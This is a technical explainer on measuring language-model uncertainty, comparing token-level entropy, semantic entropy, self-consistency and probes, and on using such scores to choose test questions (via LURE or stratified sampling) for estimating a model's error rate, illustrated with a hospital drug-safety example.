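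Suppose a model assessing a drug's safety is equally likely to write "However" or "Therefore" at one position, which gives an entropy of 0.693 nats. The probability that its final answer is "unsafe" rather than "safe" is 80% after "However" and 20% after "Therefore". Knowing the word lowers the entropy of the answer from 0.693 nats to 0.500. So 0.193 nats of the entropy at that position comes from meaning, and the other 0.500 comes from wording. If "unsafe" were equally likely after both words, all 0.693 nats would come from wording.

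Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) found in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's choice of connective carried 0.81 nats of information about the next content token. That is more than the 0.693 nats needed to settle an even choice between two options, so the connectives were clearly not interchangeable. But the next content token may itself be just a choice of wording, so the result doesn't show how often a connective changed the final answer.

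If models phrase things less consistently on topics they know poorly, the wording term in token-averaged entropy could also help identify some errors indirectly. This may be one reason token-averaged entropy ranked search agents' answers fairly well for Shi and colleagues, though their results don't show which term was responsible.

### How much of the entropy is wording

No published study seems to have directly measured how much of a current model's entropy comes from wording. To do so, researchers would need many answers to each question and a reliable way to decide which answers mean the same thing.

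Common methods for deciding whether two answers mean the same thing can be badly wrong. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested models that judge whether one sentence implies another, using 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed in length, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital. The average similarity score was only 0.29, where 1 would mean full agreement. A study that relied on these judgements would count some rewording as a difference in meaning, and so underestimate the share of entropy that comes from wording.

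Papamichalis and Ruane made the closest measurement, using a list of 71 connectives together with formatting tokens. They split the entropy at each position into three parts: whether the next token is on the list, which listed token it is, and which content token it is otherwise. The first two parts made up about 32% of the average entropy when Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct solved grade-school maths problems. In a reasoning model of the same size, they made up 38% on those problems and 39% on harder ones.

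The true wording share could be higher or lower than these figures. The split counts a choice between "total" and "sum" as content, although only the wording differs, and it counts a choice between "however" and "therefore" as a connective, although that choice may reflect doubt about the answer. The models were also small and the problems were all maths, so the shares could be quite different for a large model answering drug questions.

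Ignoring the connectives would still change which parts of an answer look uncertain. Papamichalis and Ruane compared the fifth of positions with the highest total entropy to the fifth with the highest content entropy alone. In the two tuned models, only 48% to 59% of the positions were in both groups.

### Low entropy that is mostly wording

Overconfidence lowers entropy and rewording raises it, but the two faults don't cancel out, because overconfidence removes entropy about meaning, which is the part useful for choosing examples to label.

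Suppose a base model is evenly split between two meanings and has four equally likely wordings for each. Its entropy is 0.693 nats for meaning plus 1.386 for wording, or 2.079 in total. After tuning, it gives one meaning a probability of 99% and has two equally likely wordings for each. Its entropy is now 0.056 nats for meaning plus 0.693 for wording, or 0.749 in total. The total has fallen by 64%, but wording's share of it has risen from 67% to 93%. If this happened across the hospital's pool, the scores would be low, and the differences between them would mostly reflect how many ways the model can phrase each answer.

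This happens only if tuning narrows the range of meanings more than the range of wordings. The best evidence that it can comes from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), which followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through its training stages and drew 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks. Variety of meaning, measured by the average distance between numerical representations of the answers, fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 and 0.11 in two tuned versions. Variety of wording, measured by counting distinct word sequences, stayed stable or rose. On story prompts, variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in one version, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

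These measures are not entropies, and the changes may have other causes. A base model that repeats itself produces few distinct word sequences, so some of the rise may reflect better writing. Some of the fall in variety of meaning may reflect better answers rather than overconfidence. Correct answers to the same problem have to agree, and on grade-school maths one tuned version was right in 93% of its attempts, compared with 56% for the base model.

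Other results suggest that tuned models vary their wording less too. Karouzos and colleagues found that the final reinforcement learning stage made wording more uniform on nearly all tasks. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that newer instruction-tuned models produced text with much less varied vocabulary and grammar than older base models did. Because the models differed in generation as well as training, tuning may not be the only cause. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), preference tuning reduced variety of wording in programming but increased it in creative writing, so the effect probably depends on the task.

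In Papamichalis and Ruane's figures, the share of connectives and formatting doesn't rise consistently either. When the models read the same worked solutions, instruction tuning raised that share from 26.5% to 28.3% for Qwen2.5 1.5B but lowered it from 32.8% to 29.4% for a version trained on more maths. Training the maths version on another model's reasoning instead raised the share to 40.3%.

Rewording is a plausible reason for token-level entropy to fail in a tuned model, but the size of its effect has to be checked case by case. Liu and colleagues named rewording as one cause of their failed test but did not measure how much of the entropy came from it. Their score based on meaning also failed, so rewording can't have been the only problem.

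## Scoring meanings instead of tokens

Semantic entropy removes the part of the entropy that comes from wording, leaving only the part that comes from meaning. The hospital can't calculate it from a single answer, because the token probabilities don't show which of the other possible answers mean the same thing. It must have the model answer each question several times and compare the answers' meanings.

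### From ten answers to one number

Kuhn and colleagues introduced a procedure that starts by sampling several answers to the same question. A second, much smaller model then sorts the answers into groups. Given two texts, it classifies whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. "Avoid ibuprofen and aspirin" entails "Avoid ibuprofen", but the reverse doesn't hold, so those two answers go into different groups. The smaller model is also given the question, because "Paris" isn't a claim by itself but means the same as "The capital of France is Paris" when it answers a question about France's capital.

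The last step is to find each group's share of the answers and take the entropy of those shares:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c \hat{p}_c \ln \hat{p}_c$$

Suppose the model answers the warfarin question ten times. Six answers say to avoid ibuprofen, three say that a low dose is fine, and one says that any dose is fine. These shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a semantic entropy of 0.898 nats.

This example counts the answers in each group, whereas Kuhn and colleagues added up the probabilities that the model gave to them. Counting needs only the text, so it works with commercial services that return no log-probabilities. The original estimate also took an unweighted average of the negative logarithms of the group probabilities, so a group with a probability of 0.1 affected the result as much as one with 0.6. For the three groups above, that would give 1.339 nats. Aichberger and colleagues got better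 results when they replaced the original estimate with the weighted, count-based version.

### Parsed answers and self-consistency

Grouping is much easier when every answer ends in a number, a letter, or a yes or no. A short program can extract the final answers and group identical ones without an entailment model. It ignores the text before them, so two 500-token explanations that both end in "unsafe" count as the same answer even if their wording differs. The program still needs rules for equivalent forms, such as "0.5 g" and "500 mg".

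Self-consistency is a simpler score based on the same groups. It is the share of answers in the largest group, which is 0.6 in the warfarin example. Nakkiran and colleagues used this share as a model's confidence when they compared base and tuned models. The hospital can subtract it from one to get an acquisition score.

| Split of ten answers | Semantic entropy (nats) | One minus self-consistency |
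|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.325 | 0.1 |
| 5, 5 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.898 | 0.4 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.228 | 0.4 |

The two scores can rank questions differently for labeling. Semantic entropy ranks the 6, 3, 1 split above the even split because it has more groups, while self-consistency puts the even split first. Self-consistency has the advantage that the hospital can check its calibration, which isn't possible for an entropy in nats.

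### How well it ranks errors

In the 2023 experiments, semantic entropy predicted errors on trivia questions better than predictive entropy did, with or without length normalisation, and better than asking the model whether its answer was true. Its lead grew with model size. However, the models were old base models from the OPT family, and more recent comparisons are less one-sided.

In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of score on trivia questions that small models answered without reasoning first. The table lists their AUROCs alongside those of Shi and colleagues, whose search agents answered yes-or-no questions and questions that require facts from several articles.

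| Study | Model | Questions | Token-averaged entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | Several articles | 0.713 | 0.753 |
| Shi and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Several articles | 0.798 | 0.830 |
| Shi and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | Yes or no | 0.660 | 0.692 |
| Ou and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B | Trivia | 0.694 | 0.699 |
| Ou and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | Trivia | 0.825 | 0.753 |

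For the search agents, semantic entropy was better by 0.03 to 0.04, though it needed ten runs per question. On the yes-or-no questions, plain predictive entropy did equally well, perhaps because the answers varied little in wording.

On trivia, token-averaged entropy was clearly the better score for Qwen3 4B. For Llama 3.2 1B, it reached only 0.581 on the same questions, while counting the groups reached 0.809. So the better score can depend on the model even when the questions are the same.

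The comparison closest to the hospital's situation is *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026), which tested larger tuned models: GPT-4.1 and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. It scored each method by how much accuracy improved as the least certain answers were discarded, with 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. On 539 questions with a single right answer, token-averaged entropy and semantic entropy effectively tied, with average scores of 0.593 and 0.589.

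The questions were then rewritten to have several right answers, for example by asking for one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. Both scores got worse, to 0.405 for token-averaged entropy and 0.429 for semantic entropy. Grouping answers by meaning doesn't help here, because the right answers differ in meaning.

Ambiguous questions caused the opposite problem. When Goloburda and colleagues removed a detail needed to answer, the models almost never asked for it. They assumed one interpretation and answered confidently, so their uncertainty tended to be lower than on questions they got wrong. Low uncertainty can therefore hide questions worth testing. The hospital's question about grapefruit juice gives no dose, so the target model may well get it wrong, but ten answers that all assume the same dose would have a semantic entropy of zero.

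Newer comparisons don't support the claim that token-level scores are generally poor on free-form text, though *Position* (2026), a paper critical of the whole approach, still describes them that way, citing the 2023 results. *Position* also shows how much the choice between two meaning-based scores can matter. It compared semantic entropy with a score that uses degrees of similarity between answers instead of all-or-nothing groups, on science questions answered by Qwen2.5 32B. The most uncertain 10% of questions by each score had a Jaccard similarity (the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on either) of 0.134, so each list shared about 24% of its questions with the other, compared with 10% for two random lists. If the hospital's pool behaved the same way, switching between these scores would replace about three quarters of a top-k batch.

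### What it costs

The hospital needs 100,000 answers, ten for each of 10,000 questions. Generating them is cheap if the answers are short and come from a small open model, but using a large reasoning model could cost more than the pharmacist.

Nearly all of the computation goes into generating the answers. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how much computation several scores required for six models on three sets of questions. Semantic entropy required 2.5% to 8.4% more than predictive entropy, which uses the same samples without grouping them. It required 3,700 to 19,000 times as much as perplexity, a score based on the token probabilities of one answer. That ratio overstates the practical difference, presumably because perplexity takes almost no computation once the answer exists. The hospital needs one answer per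 question anyway, so for its purposes the comparison is closer to ten generations against one.

Ten answers form 45 pairs, but the hospital can compare each new answer with just one member of each existing group. If the answers in the warfarin example arrive group by group, this takes 12 comparisons. This shortcut relies on consistent judgements. If a model labels A and B as matching, and B and C as matching, but not A and C, the groups depend on the order of the answers.

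Comparisons take a lot of computation if a large language model makes them. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) checked whether each pair of 16 answers matched, which accounted for 120 of the 136 judgements per question. The researchers also tried matching answers by the words they share, which takes almost no computation. For an ordinary tuned Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.747 to 0.692.

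### Grouping mistakes and small samples

Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of the entailment model's judgements by hand and found that 92.7% were right on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a passage. The answers were short, and such judgements can be far less accurate when answers differ in length, as Hoche and colleagues found with their pairs of correct answers.

A grouping mistake can change a score considerably. If the entailment model wrongly splits the group of six warfarin answers into four and two, semantic entropy rises from 0.898 to 1.280 nats, which brings back some of the noise from wording. Long answers are especially prone to such mistakes because each tends to include a detail that the others leave out, so they don't entail each other. If all ten answers are placed in separate groups, the score is ln 10, or 2.303 nats, whether or not the model is uncertain. The hospital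 could avoid this by asking the model for a one-line conclusion and grouping only the conclusions.

Even with perfect grouping, ten answers give a coarse score. Their group sizes can combine in only 42 ways, so many of 10,000 questions will tie. Small samples also miss unlikely meanings. If the model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the true semantic entropy is 0.325 nats, but ten samples will miss the second answer 35% of the time ($0.9^{10} = 0.349$), which makes the score zero. Twenty samples still miss it 12% of the time, and it takes 29 to reduce that chance below 5%.

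Proportional sampling can never select a question that scores zero, so the hospital would have to set a minimum probability or put the zero-scoring questions in a separate group, as Liu and colleagues did.

More samples do improve the ranking. Yu and colleagues found that the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama 3.1 8B, on questions that need facts from several articles, rose from 0.69 with 8 answers to 0.74 with 32. Aichberger and colleagues instead searched deliberately for answers with different meanings. Their method uses the entailment model to find the words that matter most to an answer's meaning. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" changes the meaning, while replacing "proposed" with "introduced" does not. The method substitutes a likely alternative for an important word and lets the model finish the sentence from there. It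 then gives the new answer less weight to correct for having sought it out. This gave better uncertainty estimates than ordinary sampling and took less computation. However, the hospital would need direct access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

### Confident errors still score zero

Semantic entropy removes the noise that wording adds to the score, but it does not remove overconfidence. It measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning, so if overconfidence has made them agree, grouping them by meaning can't reveal the model's uncertainty.

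Suppose the model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.99. Ten samples all agree 90% of the time, and the score is then exactly zero, as it is for a right answer the model is sure of. Token-averaged entropy stays slightly above zero in such cases, although it may mostly reflect differences in wording.

Yu and colleagues provide direct evidence that tuned models stay overconfident after grouping. They converted semantic entropy into a confidence with the formula $e^{-\text{SE}}$, which gives 0.41 for the warfarin example. On the questions that need several articles, Qwen2.5 7B had an accuracy of 24%, well below its confidence, and an ECE of 0.305. The formula never gives a higher confidence than the share of the largest group, so self-consistency would have given confidence at least as high.

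Some errors also persist however the question is asked. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B got wrong and asked them again with different phrasings, instructions and sampling settings. When the models were told to give only an answer, they were confidently wrong under every condition for 36% of the errors. The wrong answer didn't have to be the same each time, so sampling could still reveal disagreement in some of these cases.

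When one of the instructions allowed the model to say "I don't know", only 4% of errors remained confidently wrong throughout, and the model expressed doubt at least once in another 32%. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed about half of that 4% on average, compared with 36% of the errors that some rewording corrected. The detectors varied widely, so the size of this gap is uncertain. The hospital could still add such an instruction with almost no effort and treat "I don't know" as a reason to send the question to the pharmacist.

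### Rewording the question

If a model's confidence depends on how a question is phrased, asking it in several ways can reveal uncertainty that repeated sampling misses. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) paraphrased each question and measured how much the answers varied across the paraphrases. For example, they reworded a question about who came after Balfour as "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?"

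For GPT-3.5 on trivia questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.756 when computed from six answers to one phrasing. Using one answer to each of six phrasings raised it to 0.803, about the same as using 12 answers to one phrasing (0.801), although rewording also requires writing the paraphrases. On a set of search-engine questions, the gain from rewording was smaller, from 0.602 to 0.620.

Rewording the question helped a tuned model much more than its base version. Cox and colleagues drew 12 answers per question from Llama 2 7B and scored how much they differed in meaning. Spreading the answers over six phrasings raised AUROC on trivia from 0.792 to 0.836 for the chat model, but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for the base model. Phrasing also accounted for more of the variation in the chat model's answers than in the base model's. This suggests that some of a tuned model's overconfidence is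 specific to one phrasing and disappears under others. These models are old, however. The hospital would also have to check that its paraphrases keep every dose and condition.

### Disagreement between models, and probes

Another option is to compare the answers of different models. Suppose one model gives answer A a probability of 99% and answer B 1%, while a second model reverses these probabilities. Each distribution has an entropy of 0.056 nats, but their average is an even split, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. A confident error can therefore get a high score if the other model doesn't make the same error.

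This is why averaging several networks helped Kossen and colleagues with image classifiers. Kuhn and colleagues expected that using several models would improve semantic entropy too, but considered training them too expensive. The hospital could use existing models from different developers instead of training its own. The main risk is that models trained on similar text make the same mistakes.

A probe is a small model that makes a prediction from a language model's internal activations, the numbers the language model computes while processing text. Semantic entropy probes predict the semantic entropy of a question from the activations of a single answer, so once trained they don't need repeated sampling. Training one requires sampled answers but no labels from the pharmacist.

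In tests by Shi and colleagues, these probes had AUROCs of 0.690, 0.788 and 0.670 in the three settings in the table above. They did worse than semantic entropy in all three and better than token-averaged entropy only on the yes-or-no questions. A probe that approximates semantic entropy should also tend to give low scores to the same confident errors.

Activations can provide more information when a probe learns from actual mistakes. Shi and colleagues trained a different small model on activations and token probabilities, using 512 questions with known right answers. It reached 0.808, 0.903 and 0.719, the best results in all three settings. Kim and colleagues found that signals from internal activations were better than the other uncertainty signals they compared at detecting errors that no rewording corrected. But 512 labels is five times the hospital's labeling budget, and both kinds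 of probe require an open-weight model.

### Training a model to agree only when it is right

Yu and colleagues change the model so that agreement becomes a better sign of being right. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives every wrong answer the same reward of zero, so nothing discourages a model from repeating one wrong answer. Their method, calibration with semantic reward, has the model write eight answers to a training question and gives answer $j$ the reward

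$$r_j = Q_j + \lambda\left[Q_j a_j + (1 - Q_j)(1 - a_j)\right]$$

where $Q_j$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $a_j$ is the share of the other seven answers that mean the same. The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training.

Suppose four of the eight answers are right, three give the same wrong answer, and one gives a different wrong answer. With $\lambda = 1$, each right answer gets a reward of 1.43, each repeated wrong answer 0.71, and the lone wrong answer 1.00. Training therefore favours right answers most, and scattered mistakes over repeated ones. When Yu and colleagues left out the first term, accuracy fell to about 3%, because a model can then get a high reward by giving eight different wrong answers.

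They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 questions and tested them on four question sets, three of which were not used in training. For Qwen2.5 7B, average ECE fell from 0.259 to 0.111 and AUROC rose from 0.788 to 0.868. Rewarding only correctness left both almost unchanged, at 0.258 and 0.782. AUROC also rose by 0.087 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.062 for Mistral 7B. Average accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the accuracy with the ordinary reward.

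The hospital couldn't train its target model this way before testing it, because the training would change the model being tested. It could instead train an open-weight surrogate on public questions and use the surrogate's semantic entropy to choose what the pharmacist labels. The gains carried over to new sets of questions, but all of those sets called for short factual answers and none was specifically about medicine.

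## Choosing test examples to estimate a model's error

Berrada and colleagues found that entropy usually helps to estimate a language model's error when the model answers in one token, but Liu and colleagues found that it doesn't help when the model writes out its answers. Both studies used LURE (the levelled unbiased risk estimator) to turn a deliberately uneven sample into an estimate of the model's error on the whole pool.

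### Weights for drawing without replacement

The inverse-probability weights described earlier assume that each question goes back into the pool after the hospital draws it. If it doesn't, later draws can't reach the questions already labelled, and the plain weights give an estimate that is too low on average. Farquhar and colleagues fix this by adding the known losses back in. If the hospital draws question $i_m$ at step $m$ with probability $q_m$, it can estimate the average loss over a pool of $N$ questions as

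$$a_m = \frac{\ell_{i_m}}{N q_m} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{m-1}\ell_{i_t}$$

The first term estimates the contribution of the questions still in the pool, and the second is the exact contribution of those already labelled. Each $a_m$ is therefore right on average. A simple average of all of them would be too, but it would tend to give early draws more weight than late ones, because the first loss appears in every later $a_m$. LURE averages them unequally to remove this effect. With $M$ labels in total, the result is

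$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m \ell_{i_m}, \qquad v_m = 1 + \left(\frac{u_m}{q_m} - 1\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

Here $u_m = 1/(N-m+1)$ is the probability of picking each of the $N-m+1$ questions left at step $m$ under uniform sampling. If the hospital samples uniformly, the bracket is zero and every weight is 1. Every weight is also 1 if it labels the entire pool.

Suppose a pool has three questions, and the model gets only the first one wrong. The first question has a score of 2, the others have scores of 1, and the hospital labels two. Half the time, it draws the first question first, gives it a weight of 5/6, and estimates an error rate of 41.7%. A third of the time, it draws that question second, gives it a weight of 3/4, and estimates 37.5%. Otherwise, it doesn't draw that question and estimates zero. The estimates average 33.3%, the true rate, whereas the plain weights would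 give an average of 25%. The standard error is 15 percentage points, compared with 24 for uniform sampling.

If a question in the hospital's real pool has a tenth of the uniform probability of being chosen on the first of 100 draws, its weight is 9.9, so an error on it adds 9.9 percentage points to the estimate. Berrada and colleagues set their minimum probability at this level so that the estimate is right on average, but the minimum also prevents much larger weights.

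### Where entropy works: one-token answers

Berrada and colleagues first tested four tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews and of financial news, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, and detecting hate speech. They used only the model's probabilities for the label words at a single position, so rewording could not affect the entropy.

Earlier active testing methods often retrained the surrogate as labels arrived. Here the surrogate learned the task from 50 labelled examples in its prompt and then stayed fixed. Those examples would use half of the hospital's budget, although some of the targets used the same ones. For targets that used none, the researchers adjusted the comparison with uniform sampling.

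The score for each question was the cross-entropy between the surrogate's probabilities $\pi$ and the target's probabilities $f$:

$$-\sum_y \pi(y)\ln f(y)$$

This is the target's expected loss according to the surrogate. The squared error of the estimate was a median of 32% lower than with uniform sampling across the four tasks, four versions of Llama 2 as targets, two surrogates and budgets of up to 400 labels. Squared error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of labels, so 100 labels chosen this way would give about the same squared error as 147 random ones.

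In a separate test, they used only the 7-billion-parameter model's entropy to choose examples for the 70-billion-parameter model, and found that this worked surprisingly well. The hospital would then need to run its target model only on the 100 chosen questions.

For the same pair of models, however, the full cross-entropy score had mixed results, so entropy could match it without being very good. With 100 labels, sampling by the full score gave a squared error 38% lower than uniform sampling on financial news and 13% lower on film reviews, but 14% higher on hate speech and 25% higher on subjectivity. The score did better on tasks where it correlated more strongly with the target's actual loss; the correlations were 0.39, 0.22, 0.15 and −0.03, in the same order.

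The published errors include ten more tests of entropy, in which the surrogate and the target are the same model with the same prompt, so their cross-entropy is that model's entropy. The table gives the squared error in each test divided by the squared error under uniform sampling, so values below 1 favour entropy. It includes MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, which the 32% figure excludes.

| Task | 7B, 100 labels | 7B, 400 labels | 70B, 100 labels | 70B, 400 labels |
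|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Subjectivity | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Hate speech | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| Film reviews | 0.88 | 1.06 | 1.78 | 3.43 |
| MMLU | 0.86 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 1.40 |

Choosing test examples by entropy beat uniform sampling in eight of the ten cases with 100 labels and in six of the ten with 400. Entropy did worst on film reviews, but this failure disappeared after the researchers removed some reviews, most of which were mislabelled.

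### A harder exam needs a better surrogate

On MMLU, the choice of surrogate mattered a lot. The table shows the relative squared error with 100 labels. Each surrogate had five labelled examples in its prompt, and the targets had either five or none.

| Target | Llama 2 7B surrogate | Llama 2 70B surrogate | Gemma 3 4B surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, no examples | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
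| Llama 2 7B, five examples | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 1.29 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Llama 2 70B, five examples | 1.23 | 1.10 | 0.83 |

The 7B surrogate answered only 42% of the questions correctly. A surrogate this inaccurate can't identify the questions the target model gets wrong, so choosing test examples with it gave worse error estimates than uniform sampling for both versions of the 70B model, which scored 61% and 65%.

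Gemma was the best surrogate for the 70B model, even though its accuracy was only 58%. Berrada and colleagues attribute this to its coming from a different model family, so its predictions can differ from Llama's where Llama is confidently wrong. Kossen and colleagues had found the same with image classifiers, where a random forest, a much simpler model, was the best surrogate for a neural network. They advise against using a model as its own surrogate unless there is good reason to trust its uncertainty.

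After 400 labels on MMLU, the two Llama surrogates had squared errors 30% and 40% higher than uniform sampling for the 70B model with examples, and even Gemma had lost its advantage. Berrada and colleagues are a little generous in calling the failures graceful, meaning that the results stay close to those of uniform sampling.

### Where entropy fails: written answers

Liu and colleagues extended the method to models that write out their answers. They used two versions of MMLU, GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and MMBench (questions about images). The surrogates and targets came from the Qwen 3.5, Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4 families, and the weaker model in each pair was the surrogate. A program extracted the final answer from the target's text and marked it right or wrong.

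Their first attempt kept LURE and used the surrogate's token-averaged entropy as the score. With 100 labels, it didn't beat uniform sampling on any of the four benchmarks. They blame rewording, overconfidence and the surrogate's entropy being only moderately correlated with the target's. This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it, give a figure for the correlation or show how widely the entropies were spread.

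They then replaced token-averaged entropy with semantic entropy, which should have removed the effect of rewording. This also failed on all four benchmarks, so they attribute the failures mainly to LURE's large weights.

Results from image classification, which involves no wording, support this. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues found that LURE did worse than uniform sampling on two such tasks, probably because their surrogate predicted the target model's losses poorly.

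But the many questions with a semantic entropy of exactly zero are a special problem for LURE. It leaves out their errors if they have no chance of selection, and gives any error among them an enormous weight if that chance is tiny. Liu and colleagues mention no minimum probability for this test, so the failure may come from how they treated the zeros.

### Sampling within strata

Their replacement uses stratified sampling, which divides the pool into groups called strata, draws questions uniformly within each, and weights each stratum's result by the stratum's size. The scores determine only which stratum a question belongs to and how many labels each stratum gets.

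Suppose the hospital divides its pool into the two halves from the earlier example, with error rates of 50% and 20%. A random sample of 100 might contain 58 questions from the harder half, which would push the estimate up. Taking exactly 50 from each half removes this source of error and lowers the standard error from 4.8 points to 4.5. That is slightly better than the 4.6 points from the ideal form of proportional sampling, which leaves the number from each half to chance.

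The hospital can also take more labels from the strata where they are most useful. If stratum $h$ contains a share $W_h$ of the pool, its losses have a standard deviation $\sigma_h$, and it gets $m_h$ labels, the variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat{R}) = \sum_h \frac{W_h^2\sigma_h^2}{m_h}$$

One more label in stratum $h$ reduces the variance by about $W_h^2\sigma_h^2/m_h^2$. The best allocation makes this reduction equal in every stratum, so $m_h$ should be proportional to $W_h\sigma_h$. This rule is called Neyman allocation.

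In the example, it would give 56 labels to the harder half and 44 to the easier half, which would reduce the variance by only another 1%. But if the error rates were 50% and 2%, it would give the halves 78 and 22 labels, and the variance would be 24% lower than with 50 labels each. Very easy questions need few labels because their results hardly vary.

Neyman allocation requires the standard deviation of the target's loss in each stratum, which the hospital can't know before labelling. Liu and colleagues estimate it from the surrogate in four steps:

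1. The surrogate answers every question ten times. The researchers calculate the semantic entropy of the ten answers and their self-consistency, the share that give the most common answer.
2. Questions with a semantic entropy of zero form the first stratum. The rest go into four equally large strata, in order of semantic entropy.
3. If $N_h$ is the number of questions in stratum $h$ and $p_h$ is their average self-consistency, the stratum gets labels in proportion to $N_h\left(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)} + 0.75\right)$.
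4. The researchers draw that many questions uniformly within each stratum, have them labelled, and average the strata's error rates, weighted by $N_h$.

The square root is the standard deviation of a result that is right with probability $p_h$ and wrong otherwise, so the rule uses self-consistency as a proxy for the target's accuracy. The table applies the rule to a made-up example with 1,000 questions and 100 labels.

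| Stratum | Questions | Self-consistency | Estimated spread | Labels | Labels by size alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero entropy | 400 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 30 | 40 |
| Low | 150 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 16 | 15 |
| Fairly low | 150 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 18 | 15 |
| Fairly high | 150 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 18 | 15 |
| High | 150 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 18 | 15 |

Without the added 0.75, the zero-entropy stratum would get only the minimum of one label. That label would represent 400 questions, so a single confident error would add 40 percentage points to the error estimate.

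With it, the multiplier for any stratum lies between 0.75 and 1.25, so every question has at least about 60% of its chance of selection under uniform sampling. One error can add at most about 1.7 percentage points to an estimate from 100 labels, however confident the surrogate was. The estimate is also correct on average, because every question in a stratum has the same chance of selection.

### How many labels this saves

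Liu and colleagues measured how many labels each method needed to reach the same mean squared error.

| Benchmark | Surrogate and target | Uniform labels | Stratified labels | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Qwen 3.5 4B, 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3.5 2B, 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench | Qwen3-VL 2B, 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

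The average saving is 22.9%. If the hospital did equally well, it could get the same precision from 77 labels as from 100 random ones, but a small model would have to write 100,000 answers. The largest saving may be slightly overstated, because the researchers also used MMLU-Redux to compare settings such as the number of strata.

They used the same benchmark, with a 2B surrogate and a 9B target, to test which parts of the method mattered. Averaged over budgets from 50 to 800 labels, the method's mean squared error was 83.7% of uniform sampling's. Allocating labels by stratum size alone gave 91.4%, and true Neyman allocation, which requires every label in advance, gave 82.8%. This suggests that about half of the gain came from dividing the pool into strata and the rest from allocating labels unevenly.

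These figures are noisier than they look. With 100 labels, the method's relative error was 80.7%, lower than the 85.7% for Neyman allocation, which is supposed to be unbeatable. Each result comes from 3,000 simulated samples, so a ratio of two mean squared errors has a standard error of around 3 points.

The researchers also changed the added constant from 0.75 to 5. No stratum's sampling rate could then be more than 10% above another's, so the result should have been close to the 91.4% for allocation by size, but it was 87.6%. The method probably beats uniform sampling, since it did so across all the benchmarks and budgets tested, but the benefit of its allocation rule is uncertain.

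Liu and colleagues tested semantic entropy with both LURE and strata, but they tested token-averaged entropy only with LURE. Token-averaged entropy might have worked fairly well with strata, because strata of equal size depend only on the order of the scores, so a narrow range of scores would do no harm.

They also did not try LURE with scores compressed as strongly as in their allocation rule. Their results show that stratification with semantic entropy works, but not that semantic entropy is necessary or that LURE must fail.

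### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in too many other ways to show that entropy works for single tokens and fails for sentences.

| | Berrada and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target's output | One token | Text with a final answer |
| Loss | Negative log-probability of the correct label | Right or wrong |
| Models | Llama 2, Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5, Qwen3-VL, GPT-5.4 |
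| Error of the estimate | Median squared error | Mean squared error |
| Minimum probability | A tenth of uniform | None mentioned |

The choice between base and chat models may matter because instruction tuning harms calibration. Berrada and colleagues don't mention the chat versions of Llama 2, so they probably used the base models, whose entropies should be more reliable.

The choice between median and mean could matter even more. Large weights usually cause large errors in only a small share of samples, which raise the mean squared error but barely affect the median. In the earlier pool where 20 confident errors had almost no chance of selection, the mean squared error was 3.6 times that of uniform sampling, but the median would have been lower. The 32% improvement therefore describes a typical run, and it might shrink or disappear if measured by the mean. A hospital that can run the test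 only once should also consider the bad runs.

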